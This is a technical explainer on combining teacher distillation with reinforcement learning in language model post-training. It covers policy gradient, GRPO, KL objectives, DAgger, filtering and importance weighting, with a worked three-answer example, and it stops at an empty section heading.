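# Combining a teacher's guidance with reinforcement learning in language model post-training

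## Background: policies, teachers, rewards and the three choices every method makes

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards, and it turns the text predictor into a model that follows instructions, solves mathematics problems or operates software. Developers guide the model at this stage in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, a checker or a test gives each finished answer a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In distillation, the model, called the student, learns to imitate a stronger model, called the teacher. Many pipelines use both.

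Reinforcement learning and copying a teacher's outputs have different weaknesses, which *On-Policy Distillation*, a blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains with chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and learning only the result at the end of the game, which doesn't show which moves mattered. Copying a teacher's outputs is like watching a grandmaster, whose games pass through positions that a novice rarely reaches. The post proposes that a teacher grade every move of the student's own games. This addresses both weaknesses, but the grades reflect the teacher's judgment rather than the result of the game, and the student can pick up the teacher's bad habits along with the good ones. Whether a student trained on a mixture of grades and results becomes as good at the task as it could be, or only a good copy of its teacher, depends on details that are often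 not clear from the methods' names.

### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action in each state. A language model fits this definition closely. The action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the answer so far. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the rest of the setup. Choosing a token appends it to the prefix, with no further randomness, and the process stops when the model emits a special end-of-sequence token. The reward is zero at every step except the last.

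A rollout is one complete answer sampled from a policy, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a model that uses tools, a rollout is a complete run in an environment, and the state also includes what the tools returned. The task reward is the score that a checker, a test or the environment gives the finished rollout, and it does not depend on the teacher.

*CPGD* (2025) distinguishes the token-level view from a response-level view, which treats the whole answer as a single action. The response-level view is simpler when the individual tokens don't matter, and it is enough for a small example that illustrates much of the theory. Suppose a prompt asks for a program, and only three answers are possible. Answer A passes every test and earns a reward of 1, answer B passes 60% of them and earns 0.6, and answer C passes none and earns 0. The teacher gives A, B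 and C the probabilities 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, so its expected reward is 0.10 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.58. The untrained student gives them 0.01, 0.29 and 0.70, for an expected reward of 0.184.

The teacher therefore scores about three times as high as the student, but it is a poor guide to the best answer, A, because it gives that answer only one time in ten. A policy that always answered B would score 0.6, which is higher than the teacher's score, and one that always answered A would score 1.

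### Measuring how far the student is from the teacher

Distillation needs a number for the gap between two probability distributions. Write T for the teacher and π for the student. The cross-entropy H(T, π) = −Σ T(z) log π(z) is the average, over outcomes z drawn from the teacher, of how improbable the student finds them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, replaces the student's log-probability with a log-ratio, and its two directions average over different distributions:

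Forward KL: KL(T‖π) = Σ T(z) log [T(z) / π(z)]

Reverse KL: KL(π‖T) = Σ π(z) log [π(z) / T(z)]

For the three answers, with natural logarithms, the sums come out as follows.

| Answer | Reward | Teacher | Student | Forward KL term | Reverse KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.230 | −0.023 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.812 | −0.294 |
| C | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.195 | 1.362 |
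| Total | | | | 0.847 | 1.045 |

In row A, the student almost never gives the best answer, which raises the forward KL but barely affects the reverse KL. If the student's probability for A fell to zero, the forward KL would become infinite, as the definition in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows, whereas A's term in the reverse KL would vanish. Nearly all of the reverse KL comes from C, which the student gives far more often than the teacher does.

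Cross-entropy and forward KL differ only by a constant, the teacher's entropy H(T). *Lecture 7* of Lambert's course on post-training shows this by adding and subtracting the teacher's own log-probabilities, which gives H(T, π) = H(T) + KL(T‖π). In the example, 1.486 = 0.639 + 0.847. H(T) does not depend on the student, so training that lowers the cross-entropy lowers the forward KL by the same amount.

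Both KLs reach zero only when student and teacher agree exactly, so a student flexible enough to copy its teacher has the same target under either. The two KLs lead to different results when the student can't copy the teacher. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a teacher whose distribution has two peaks and a student that can form only one. Minimizing forward KL spreads the student's peak across both of the teacher's, including the empty region between them, while minimizing reverse KL places it on just one. Swapping the arguments of the cross-entropy has a harsher effect, because H(π, T) lacks the entropy term that would keep the student spread out. For any teacher with a single most likely answer, H(π, T) is lowest when the student puts all its probability on that answer, so in this example the student would always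 answer B.

The teacher log-ratio also recurs constantly. It is log [T(a) / π(a)] for an action a that the student has sampled, and equals 2.30 for A, 1.01 for B and −1.95 for C. Its average over the student's samples is −1.045, the negative of the reverse KL. The negated log-ratio of a single sampled token is therefore a noisy but unbiased estimate of the reverse KL at that token's prefix. Thinking Machines and Lambert both use the log-ratio as a per-token score.

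That fact also explains why Di and colleagues pair imitation of the teacher's outputs with forward KL and training on the student's outputs with reverse KL, and why Lambert describes sampling from the student as what flips the direction. This pairing is right for estimates built from sampled tokens. But when a teacher returns its full distribution at a prefix, either direction can be used there, whoever wrote the prefix, so whose outputs to train on and which loss to apply are separate choices. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023), for example, defines its basic on-policy loss with forward KL.

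### One update with three slots

Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, made these choices explicit before anyone was much concerned with language models. Their experiments used small grid worlds, and their complaint was that the literature contained dozens of formulas under one name. They wrote the whole family as a single update. In the notation used here, it is the average, over rollouts drawn from a policy q, of

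Σₜ [ −R̂ₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇ℓ(π, sₜ) ],  with R̂ₜ = r̂ₜ + r̂ₜ₊₁ + … + r̂ₙ

Here sₜ is the prefix at step t, aₜ is the token that follows it, n is the last step, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the student's parameters. The formula has the sign of a loss gradient, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Training samples a rollout from q. At each token, it raises the student's probability of that token in proportion to the reward collected from that step on, and it lowers the loss ℓ at the prefix before that token. Each method is defined by its choice of q, ℓ and r̂.

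Policy gradient, the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models, samples rollouts from the student, sets ℓ to zero and uses the task reward as r̂. Off-policy distillation samples rollouts from the teacher, uses the cross-entropy H(T, π) as ℓ and sets r̂ to zero. Basic on-policy distillation uses the same ℓ and r̂ as off-policy distillation but samples rollouts from the student.

The three slots can also take intermediate values. Agarwal and colleagues draw a fraction λ of the training outputs from the student and the rest from a fixed dataset. Putting the task reward into r̂ while keeping a teacher term gives a joint objective. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) proposes a different unification, in which each rollout has one weight, the sum of its reward and a term for agreement with demonstrations. This is compact, but unlike the three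 slots, it does not show whether a signal acts on one token or on everything that led up to it.

The distinction matters because ℓ and r̂ assign credit differently. A language model's task reward arrives only at the end, so the sum R̂ₜ is the same at every position, and a mistake in a successful answer gets the same weight as the step that corrected it. The loss ℓ is specific to each prefix but ignores how a token affects later ones. A designer can also put the teacher's score into r̂, which credits early tokens for later agreement with the teacher. Thinking Machines chose not to, and its post describes counting future tokens as "more mathematically correct" but reports no gain in practice. The choice can still change the policy that training converges to. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, constructed a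 two-step problem in which the token-by-token update settles at an expected reward of 1/3, while the full gradient of the same distillation objective reaches 2/5.

### What it means to recover the optimal policy

The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected task reward over prompts and rollouts, among the policies that the student can represent with the information it has. A small student may have no parameter setting that handles every situation well. A student that cannot tell two situations apart also has to behave the same way in both, even if its teacher can distinguish them, so its best achievable score may be lower than the teacher's.

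A method recovers the optimal policy if, with enough training, the student's expected reward approaches that maximum. In the running example, the probability of A has to approach 1, though it can't reach 1 because a language model's probabilities are never exactly 0 or 1. Beating the teacher is not enough, since a student that always answers B beats the teacher but earns 0.4 less than the maximum.

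A method can miss this target because its objective has the wrong optimum. Minimising either KL to the teacher takes the student to 0.58, and more training only makes the student match the teacher more closely. Czarnecki and colleagues observed this in 1,000 random grid worlds, after corrupting the teacher's preferred action in a quarter of the states it visited. Students that cloned the teacher improved at first, then lost reward as they reproduced its mistakes more faithfully.

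It can also miss because the update never settles. An update that follows the slope of a single function moves toward lower values of that function. The three-slot form does not guarantee this, because when q is the student, every step changes both the distribution of the rollouts and the loss on them, and the usual implementation ignores the change in distribution. Agarwal and colleagues leave it out deliberately, to keep training stable and reduce computation. Czarnecki and colleagues proved with a small counterexample that once a task reward is added to such an update, the student can in some cases circle indefinitely.

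The remaining way to fail is that the student never produces the behaviour that the reward would have reinforced. This can happen even with a good objective and a good update. Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) sample a group of rollouts per prompt and compare their rewards. With the untrained student of the example, a group of 16 contains at least one A with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. In the other 85% of groups, no answer is better than B, and the comparison favours B. Sixteen samples from the teacher would include an A 81% of the time.

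A language model gives almost any text a probability above zero, so "never" can't be taken strictly here. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, replace strict possibility with "effective support": the prefix–token pairs that a policy visits with a frequency above some small threshold. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured where that threshold lies in a toy world. They trained small models from scratch on nine million text games in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer will open it. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice.

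When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the training games, 9 of 10 reinforcement learning runs with small groups learned it. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did, and training cut the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half. The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins predicted whether a run would succeed, and a run had even odds when that number was about 35. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned the switch, so the failure depended on how rare the switch was relative to the budget. The figure of 35 comes from models of around ten million parameters and changed with the learning rate, the optimizer and the model size, so there is no reason to expect the same figure for a large model.

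The same failure appears in larger models. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), an unmodified 8-billion-parameter model never generated the quotation that would have earned a reward, so it learned nothing. On hard problems in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), a group of sixteen samples includes a success less than half the time. A teacher's written derivation raised the success rate from 12% to 59% on the problems it covered, but not on similar ones. How much a teacher can help with rarity depends heavily on the slot q. A teacher that writes rollouts can show the student A directly, while one that only scores the student's sampled tokens cannot score A until the student writes it.

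## Learning from the reward alone: policy gradient

Policy gradient maximises the expected task reward of the student's own rollouts, without a teacher. The optimal policy is defined by the same quantity, so the objective can't be wrong in the way that imitation's can. However, it is hard to reach the optimal policy by learning only from the answers that the student happens to sample.

### From expected reward to an update

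Write y for a complete answer and r(y) for its reward. The expected reward is J = Σ π(y) r(y), and its gradient is Σ r(y) ∇π(y). That sum runs over every possible answer, which is far too many to compute. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace the standard way around this to a 1992 paper by Williams. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), and substituting this into the sum turns it into an average over the student's own answers:

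∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ]

The gradient is an average over answers, so we can estimate it by sampling. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each update samples an answer, scores it, and raises the log-probability of each of its tokens in proportion to the score. The formula doesn't require differentiating the reward, so a test suite can serve as the checker.

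This update raises the probability of every sampled answer with a positive reward, including mediocre ones. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because E[b ∇log π(y)] = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇1 = 0 for any b that doesn't depend on the sampled answer. A good baseline also reduces the gradient's noise. The difference r(y) − b is called the advantage. With the untrained student's expected reward of 0.184 as the baseline, the advantages in the running example are 0.816 for A, 0.416 for B and −0.184 for C.

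Suppose that the student has one adjustable number, a logit, for each answer, and that a softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. The gradient of J with respect to an answer's logit is the answer's probability times its advantage, which is 0.008 for A, 0.121 for B and −0.129 for C. A has almost twice B's advantage, but the first step raises B's logit about fifteen times as much as A's because the student gives B 29 times as often.

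### GRPO: the group as its own baseline

Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward. GRPO, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath paper, drops the critic and compares each answer with others to the same prompt. For a group of answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

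where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the student in the example writes two Bs and six Cs, the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation 0.26, so each B gets an advantage of 1.73 and each C gets −0.58. These numbers would be the same if B had earned 1 instead of 0.6, since the division cancels the size of the gap whenever a group contains only two reward values. In a group without an A, a program that passes 60% of the tests therefore gets exactly the push that a perfect program would have got.

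The division also changes how much each prompt counts. With pass-or-fail rewards, a single success among eight answers gets an advantage of 2.65, while each success gets 1 when four of the eight succeed. According to the textbook, some researchers propose removing the division because of this bias, although doing so gives less weight to rare successes.

Every token of an answer then receives the same advantage Âᵢ, as the full objective in *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) shows. Mistaken steps in a successful answer therefore get credit too. Over enough rollouts this tends to average out, because mistaken steps appear more often in failed answers, but a long answer still has only one score for all its tokens.

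GRPO also clips the update, so that once a token's probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time, the token stops contributing to further movement in that direction. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* that this only weakly limits how much the policy changes. The first step on a new batch isn't clipped, because the current probabilities still equal those at sampling time, so a large first gradient can change the policy a lot.

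### The guarantee for exact gradients

J is not a concave function of the logits, so gradient ascent is not guaranteed in general to reach its maximum. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proved that, under certain conditions, the expected reward from every state approaches the optimum as the number of updates goes to infinity. The policy must be a tabular softmax, meaning that every action in every state has its own logit. Each update must use the exact gradient, and every state must have a positive probability of being the starting state. The step size must be at most (1 − γ)³/8, where γ is a discount factor below 1 that shrinks later rewards.

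A language model meets almost none of these conditions. Its parameters are shared among all prefixes, its gradients come from samples, and its rollouts start at prompts rather than halfway through an answer. The three-answer example has a single prompt and a separate logit for each answer, so the theorem applies if the gradients are exact, and the student would converge to always answering A.

Convergence to the best action can take a long time. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, showed that the gap to the optimum after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t, with a bound that grows as 1/c², where c is the lowest probability the best action has during training. They illustrated this with three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy came close to the optimum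 within 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, it moved toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to escape, even though every gradient was exact.

The problem is worse for sequences of decisions. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems in which the number of steps needed to converge grows doubly exponentially with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The 2019 paper gives a simpler example, using a policy whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves and a chain of H + 2 states with the reward at the far end. If the policy takes the right action less than a quarter of the time in each state, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4). For H = 100 that is about one trillionth, which is too small to guide learning.

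### What sampling changes

Sampling brings back the rarity problem from the running example. In a group of eight samples, the chance of seeing no A is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. Of all groups, 6% contain only Cs and 86.5% mix Bs and Cs, so the typical update only raises B and lowers C.

A's probability can fall as a result. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so when a group contains B and C but no A, a small step leaves A's logit unchanged and raises B's logit by as much as it lowers C's. After renormalising, each such step makes A slightly more likely while C is more common than B, and less likely once B is more common.

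Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derived the probability that a group produces an update but contains no instance of a rare correct answer. For a group of N, this probability is (1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ, where μ is the probability of any rewarded answer and τ that of the rare one. In the example, with both A and B rewarded, it is 41% for groups of 2, 87% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. Small groups often produce no update at all, and very large ones usually include the rare answer. The sizes that fit developers' compute budgets tend to lie in between, where the risk is highest.

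A group produces no update when all its rewards are equal, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. This is fairly harmless when all the answers are right, but more serious when all are wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues emphasise in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that a model is most likely to learn nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. If B's partial credit in the example were removed, so that only A earned a reward, 92% of groups of eight would produce no update. With partial credit, most of those groups instead push the model toward B.

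None of this rules out convergence. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that plain softmax policy gradient still reaches the best action, in probability, when each update uses one sampled action with a noise-free reward. Two variants that converge much faster with exact gradients lose this guarantee: natural policy gradient, which rescales the update to suit the geometry of probabilities, and a version that divides the gradient by its length. Both can converge to any action, even the worst, because they put too much probability on the actions they sample early, which they then sample more often. The proof does not cover GRPO, which also enlarges small differences when it divides by the standard deviation, so the guarantee does not carry over.

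### New abilities, or easier access to old ones?

If reward training reinforces only what the model already samples, it may never teach the model anything new. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k for large k gives a rough idea of which problems the model can solve at all. One can rise while the other falls. Suppose training makes the student in the example answer B almost every time, while A's probability drops from 0.01 to 0.001. The expected reward rises from 0.184 to about 0.6, but the chance of sampling A at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 23%.

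In 2025 Yue and colleagues reported this kind of crossover in real models. Reward-trained models were ahead at pass@1, but their base models caught up or overtook them at large k. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made existing reasoning paths easier to sample. Liu and colleagues, among others, disagreed that year, finding that longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve.

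Several 2026 results support Yue's side. Cai and colleagues trained five models with ordinary GRPO and found that pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and calls the answer "decisive". However, the test had only 30 problems, so the drop in pass@64 amounts to one problem.

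Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints on grade-school word problems. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, while simple classifiers trained to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity got no better. They take this as evidence for sharpening. But pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, so the range of problems the model could solve widened rather than narrowed. The model could also already solve nearly all the problems within 256 attempts, which left little room to show a new ability.

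The most informative experiment, in Zhang, Lu and colleagues' *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), intervenes on the model instead of only comparing scores. On 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from about 10% to 19%, but its lead was gone by pass@256 (61.4% against 61.6% for the base model). Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write the answers, substituting the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of it alone. Sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution brought no consistent gain on these problems, so reward training had done more than exaggerate the base model's preferences.

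The hybrid also solved 67.5% of the problems at pass@256, clearly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The result still suggests that the useful decisions can be separated from the loss of variety, and two other studies support this. Plyusov and colleagues scaled down GRPO's updates on prompts that the model already solves often. With groups of eight, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% without extra sampling. Ritter and colleagues replaced GRPO's objective with a regression that keeps the student close to the policy that generated the data, and they report gains in pass@k at every k from 1 to 256. At least part of the narrowing therefore comes from GRPO and its usual settings rather than from learning by reward in general.

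*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a more ambitious case for new abilities. It argues that reward training improves small steps the model can already do, and that chains of those steps then solve problems that were previously out of reach. This is plausible because gains on each step compound. A model that gets each of ten steps right 60% of the time completes the chain in 0.6% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in 60%. Whether this counts as a new ability or a sharper old one depends partly on how those terms are defined.

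Pass@k can't settle the strict version of the question either. An answer that the base model gives once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of appearing in 256 attempts, so a method that makes that answer common will seem to have created it.

### What a teacher could supply

A teacher could help assign credit to individual tokens. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer. A teacher's log-ratio gives a separate number for each token, even in a group where every answer fails. nrehiew notes in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* that this denser signal is also biased, since a large gap between teacher and student may reflect style rather than correctness.

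A teacher could also supply behaviour that the student doesn't sample. Before each of three rounds of GRPO, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned their models on teacher-written solutions to about twenty problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts. The final models' average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the base models'. The method also selected training problems by difficulty, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the teacher.

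The source need not be a stronger model. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) trains a separate explorer with a bonus for novelty, fine-tunes a student on a filtered and varied set of the explorer's solutions, and then trains the student on correctness alone. The explorer can fail often without harming the student, because the filter removes failed solutions before fine-tuning. In the running example, the teacher would supply the solutions without exploring, although most of its answers would be B.

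## Training on the teacher's outputs: off-policy distillation, with and without a reward

In off-policy distillation, the student learns from answers the teacher writes, so it can learn from good answers even when its own samples rarely contain them. But imitation trains the student to match the teacher's policy rather than to maximize reward. Adding a reward can correct this, but how well depends on where the reward is applied.

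### Fitting the student to the teacher's answers

The simplest version, which Song and Zheng trace to a 2016 paper by Kim and Rush, trains the student on the teacher's text alone. At each position, training raises the student's log-probability of the teacher's next token. This sequence-level imitation works with any teacher whose text is available. If the developer also has the teacher's probabilities, and both models use the same vocabulary, the loss can instead be the forward KL between their full next-token distributions at each prefix.

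Both versions have the same target. The token that the teacher wrote is a sample from its distribution, so the average loss is the cross-entropy, which has the same minimum as forward KL. Using the full distribution just removes the sampling noise. The KLs at the individual prefixes also add up to the KL for the complete answer:

KL(T(y)‖π(y)) = Σₜ E[ KL(T(· | sₜ)‖π(· | sₜ)) ], with each prefix sₜ drawn from the teacher

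In the running example, the average push on an answer's logit is the teacher's probability minus the student's: 0.09 for A, 0.51 for B and −0.60 for C. A gets eleven times the push that exact policy gradient gives it, because the push is no longer multiplied by the student's probability of writing A. But the push shrinks to zero as that probability reaches 0.10, when the student has copied the teacher and its average reward is 0.58. The loss contains no reward and the teacher gives A and C equally often, so the student learns to do the same.

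### How small errors compound

In practice, a student never copies its teacher exactly, and its errors can do more damage than the training loss reflects. Every prefix in training comes from the teacher, but in use the student continues its own text. After one odd token, it may have to continue a prefix unlike any in the training data, where its next token is likely to be even worse.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the damage for a task of n steps (T in the paper), each with a cost between 0 and 1. If the student disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the steps in the states that the expert visits, its total cost can exceed the expert's by up to εn². Roughly, the student has n chances to make a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to n steps.

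The quadratic growth does occur. Suppose a model has to copy the previous bit and gets it wrong once in 10,000 times. It makes 0.1 mistakes per 1,000 bits on average if it is given the correct previous bit each time. If it reads its own output instead, an error persists until a second error reverses it, and the average rises to about 47 mistakes in 1,000 bits, according to a formula that Ross and colleagues quote for sequence prediction.

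A language model receives its task reward only once, at the end, so a ruined answer loses at most that reward. If the student disagrees with the teacher at an average rate of ε per token, the chance of at least one disagreement in n tokens is at most εn. For a reward between 0 and 1, the loss of expected reward is therefore also at most εn. With one disagreement per 10,000 tokens, the loss is at most 0.1 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing, so long chains of reasoning are the least protected.

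Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The student first learns from the expert's demonstrations. It then acts by itself, the expert labels each state the student reached with the action the expert would take there, and the student trains on these labels and all the earlier data. This repeats for many rounds. The extra cost is now at most uεn, where ε is the error rate in the student's own states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the expert's cost from that point on.

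The improvement depends on u, which is a small constant if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If one mistake ruins everything that follows, u can be as large as n, and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger therefore needs an expert that can act well in situations it would not have got into, and a student that can learn those corrections. It still measures the student against the expert, so in the running example it would also aim at 0.58. On-policy distillation applies DAgger's approach to language models, and the next section compares it with off-policy distillation.

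### Why a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student

Both bounds add the student's imitation error to the expert's own cost. A stronger teacher lowers that cost but can be harder to imitate, so the student can end up worse. Song and Zheng describe a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues that related a student's loss on held-out text to the student's size, its number of training tokens and the quality of its teacher. With the student's size and number of training tokens fixed, better teachers helped up to a point, beyond which they made the student worse.

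This capacity gap depends partly on training time, because training on more tokens changes which teacher is best. When total compute is fixed, running a larger teacher also leaves less compute for training the student. Busbridge and colleagues measured prediction loss in pretraining on web text, so their results don't show which teacher would give the highest task reward in post-training.

### Filtering the teacher's answers by correctness

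The simplest way to add a reward is to run the checker on the teacher's answers and discard the failures. The student then learns to imitate only the teacher's successful answers, not its full distribution of answers. In the running example, keeping only answers with a reward of 1 leaves A as the only training answer, so the student converges to always answering A. It then scores 1, compared with the teacher's 0.58, but the teacher has to write ten answers on average to produce one A.

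A looser filter helps much less. Keeping both A and B gives the student an average reward of 0.64, because B is eight times as common among the surviving answers. Weighting each answer by its reward gives 0.67. Even a strict filter can't help with prompts the teacher never solves, and it lets through flawed reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. The student also still trains on prefixes the teacher wrote, so its errors can compound as before.

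Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models*, found that filtered imitation can reduce a student's accuracy. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, keeping only those with a correct final answer. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the fine-tuned student scored 58.0%. The untrained student scored 60.2% when given the teacher's reasoning instructions as a prompt, and the teacher scored 69.4%. On easier grade-school problems, fine-tuning raised the student's score from 81.1% to 83.5%.

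Their correction, DISCORD, multiplies the loss on each token by π/(π + T), so that training concentrates on teacher tokens that are already plausible under the student. This raised the MATH500 score to 62.6%, close to the 62.8% of a method that samples from the student throughout training. When the student and teacher assign the same probabilities, every weight is one half, so the reweighting by itself changes which tokens the student learns first but not where imitation ends up.

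Training a teacher with a reward produces many scored answers, which developers usually throw away. Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, saved these answers and used them to train students of 1.2 to 4 billion parameters. One mathematics teacher, Qwen3-4B-Base, produced about 240,000 answers during its GRPO run. Under the usual procedure, the finished teacher would have written 96,000 new ones, or 58 million tokens.

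Correctness alone was too weak a criterion for choosing among the saved answers. Students trained on one random correct saved answer per prompt scored 1.95 points lower in mathematics and 4.44 points lower in coding than students trained on new answers. Tiwari and colleagues point out that many saved answers come from early versions of the teacher, before it learned its later behaviors.

Their better recipe has two stages. The student first trains on prompts that the teacher always solved, imitating the answer with the highest probability under the teacher. On prompts with both correct and incorrect answers, it then trains with direct preference optimization (DPO), which widens the gap between the log-probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer. This makes use of incorrect answers, which imitation has to discard. On average, the recipe scored 0.37 points below the usual procedure in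 mathematics and 0.89 points above it in coding, differences too small to mean much with one training run per configuration. The first stage mattered most for students that assigned low probability to the teacher's answers. Gemma-2-2B scored 4.3% on MATH500 after DPO alone and 17.1% after both stages.

### Why teacher rollouts need importance weights

Another way to combine teacher answers with a reward is to treat the answers as rollouts in a policy gradient. A GRPO group can then produce an update even when all the student's answers fail.

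The difficulty is that the policy gradient is an average over the student's answers, and the teacher's answers come in different proportions. Averaging r(y) ∇log π(y) over them without any correction is the reward-weighted imitation described above, which ends at 0.67. The correction multiplies each term by an importance weight, π(y)/T(y):

E over teacher answers of [ (π(y)/T(y)) r(y) ∇log π(y) ] = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇J

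The weights in the example are 0.1 for A, 0.36 for B and 7 for C. The teacher writes A ten times as often as the student does, but each A counts a tenth as much, so the average push on A is again 0.008, as in ordinary policy gradient. Exact weights therefore restore the right objective but cancel the gain from the teacher writing A more often. The remaining benefit is that the student learns from A in frequent small steps instead of rare large ones.

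The weights also work only if the teacher can produce anything the student might write. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) states this condition for single tokens and notes that any softmax policy with finite logits meets it. The condition fails if the teacher samples only from its few most probable tokens.

For a long answer, the exact weight is a product of one ratio per token and can become extreme. If every ratio is 0.99, the weight of a 1,000-token answer is about 0.00004, and if every ratio is 1.01, it is about 21,000. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, considered exact weights too noisy to use, so for their off-policy baseline they weighted each token separately and clipped the weights. Weighting tokens separately introduces bias because it doesn't correct for the prefix having come from a different policy, and clipping adds more bias. Even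 with both measures, the gradient's size spiked during training.

The running example shows how far capping the weights can move the endpoint of training. Suppose the student learns only from teacher answers, with weights capped at 1.2 and no baseline. A's weight reaches the cap when π(A) reaches 0.12. Above that, A's push per unit of probability is 0.12/π(A), while B's is 0.6. The two are equal at π(A) = 0.2, so training settles there, with an expected reward of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. Exact weights would have raised the expected reward to 1. Subtracting the student's current expected reward as a baseline restores the correct endpoint in this case. A baseline can therefore change the endpoint when weights are capped, whereas with exact weights it changes only the noise.

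A limit can also be used deliberately to end the teacher's influence. *TADPO* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy for off-road driving by alternating between the student's own drives and a teacher's recorded drives. The teacher term applies only where the teacher's return exceeds the student's expected return, and it stops once the student's probability for an action exceeds 1.5 times the teacher's. In the running example, the teacher's answers could raise the probability of A to at most 0.15. At that level, 73% of groups of eight contain an A, so ordinary reward training can raise the probability further.

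In simulation, the TADPO student completed 75% of the test routes with steep slopes, 85% of those with obstacles and 67% of mixed ones. Students trained with reward alone or with DAgger completed none, although the DAgger students covered between 58% and 83% of the distance on average. Wu and colleagues attribute DAgger's failures to compounding errors, but DAgger was designed to prevent those. A likelier reason is that the student often couldn't predict what the teacher would do, because the teacher followed waypoints 6 metres apart and the student saw only waypoints 80 metres apart.

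### Teacher answers inside a GRPO group

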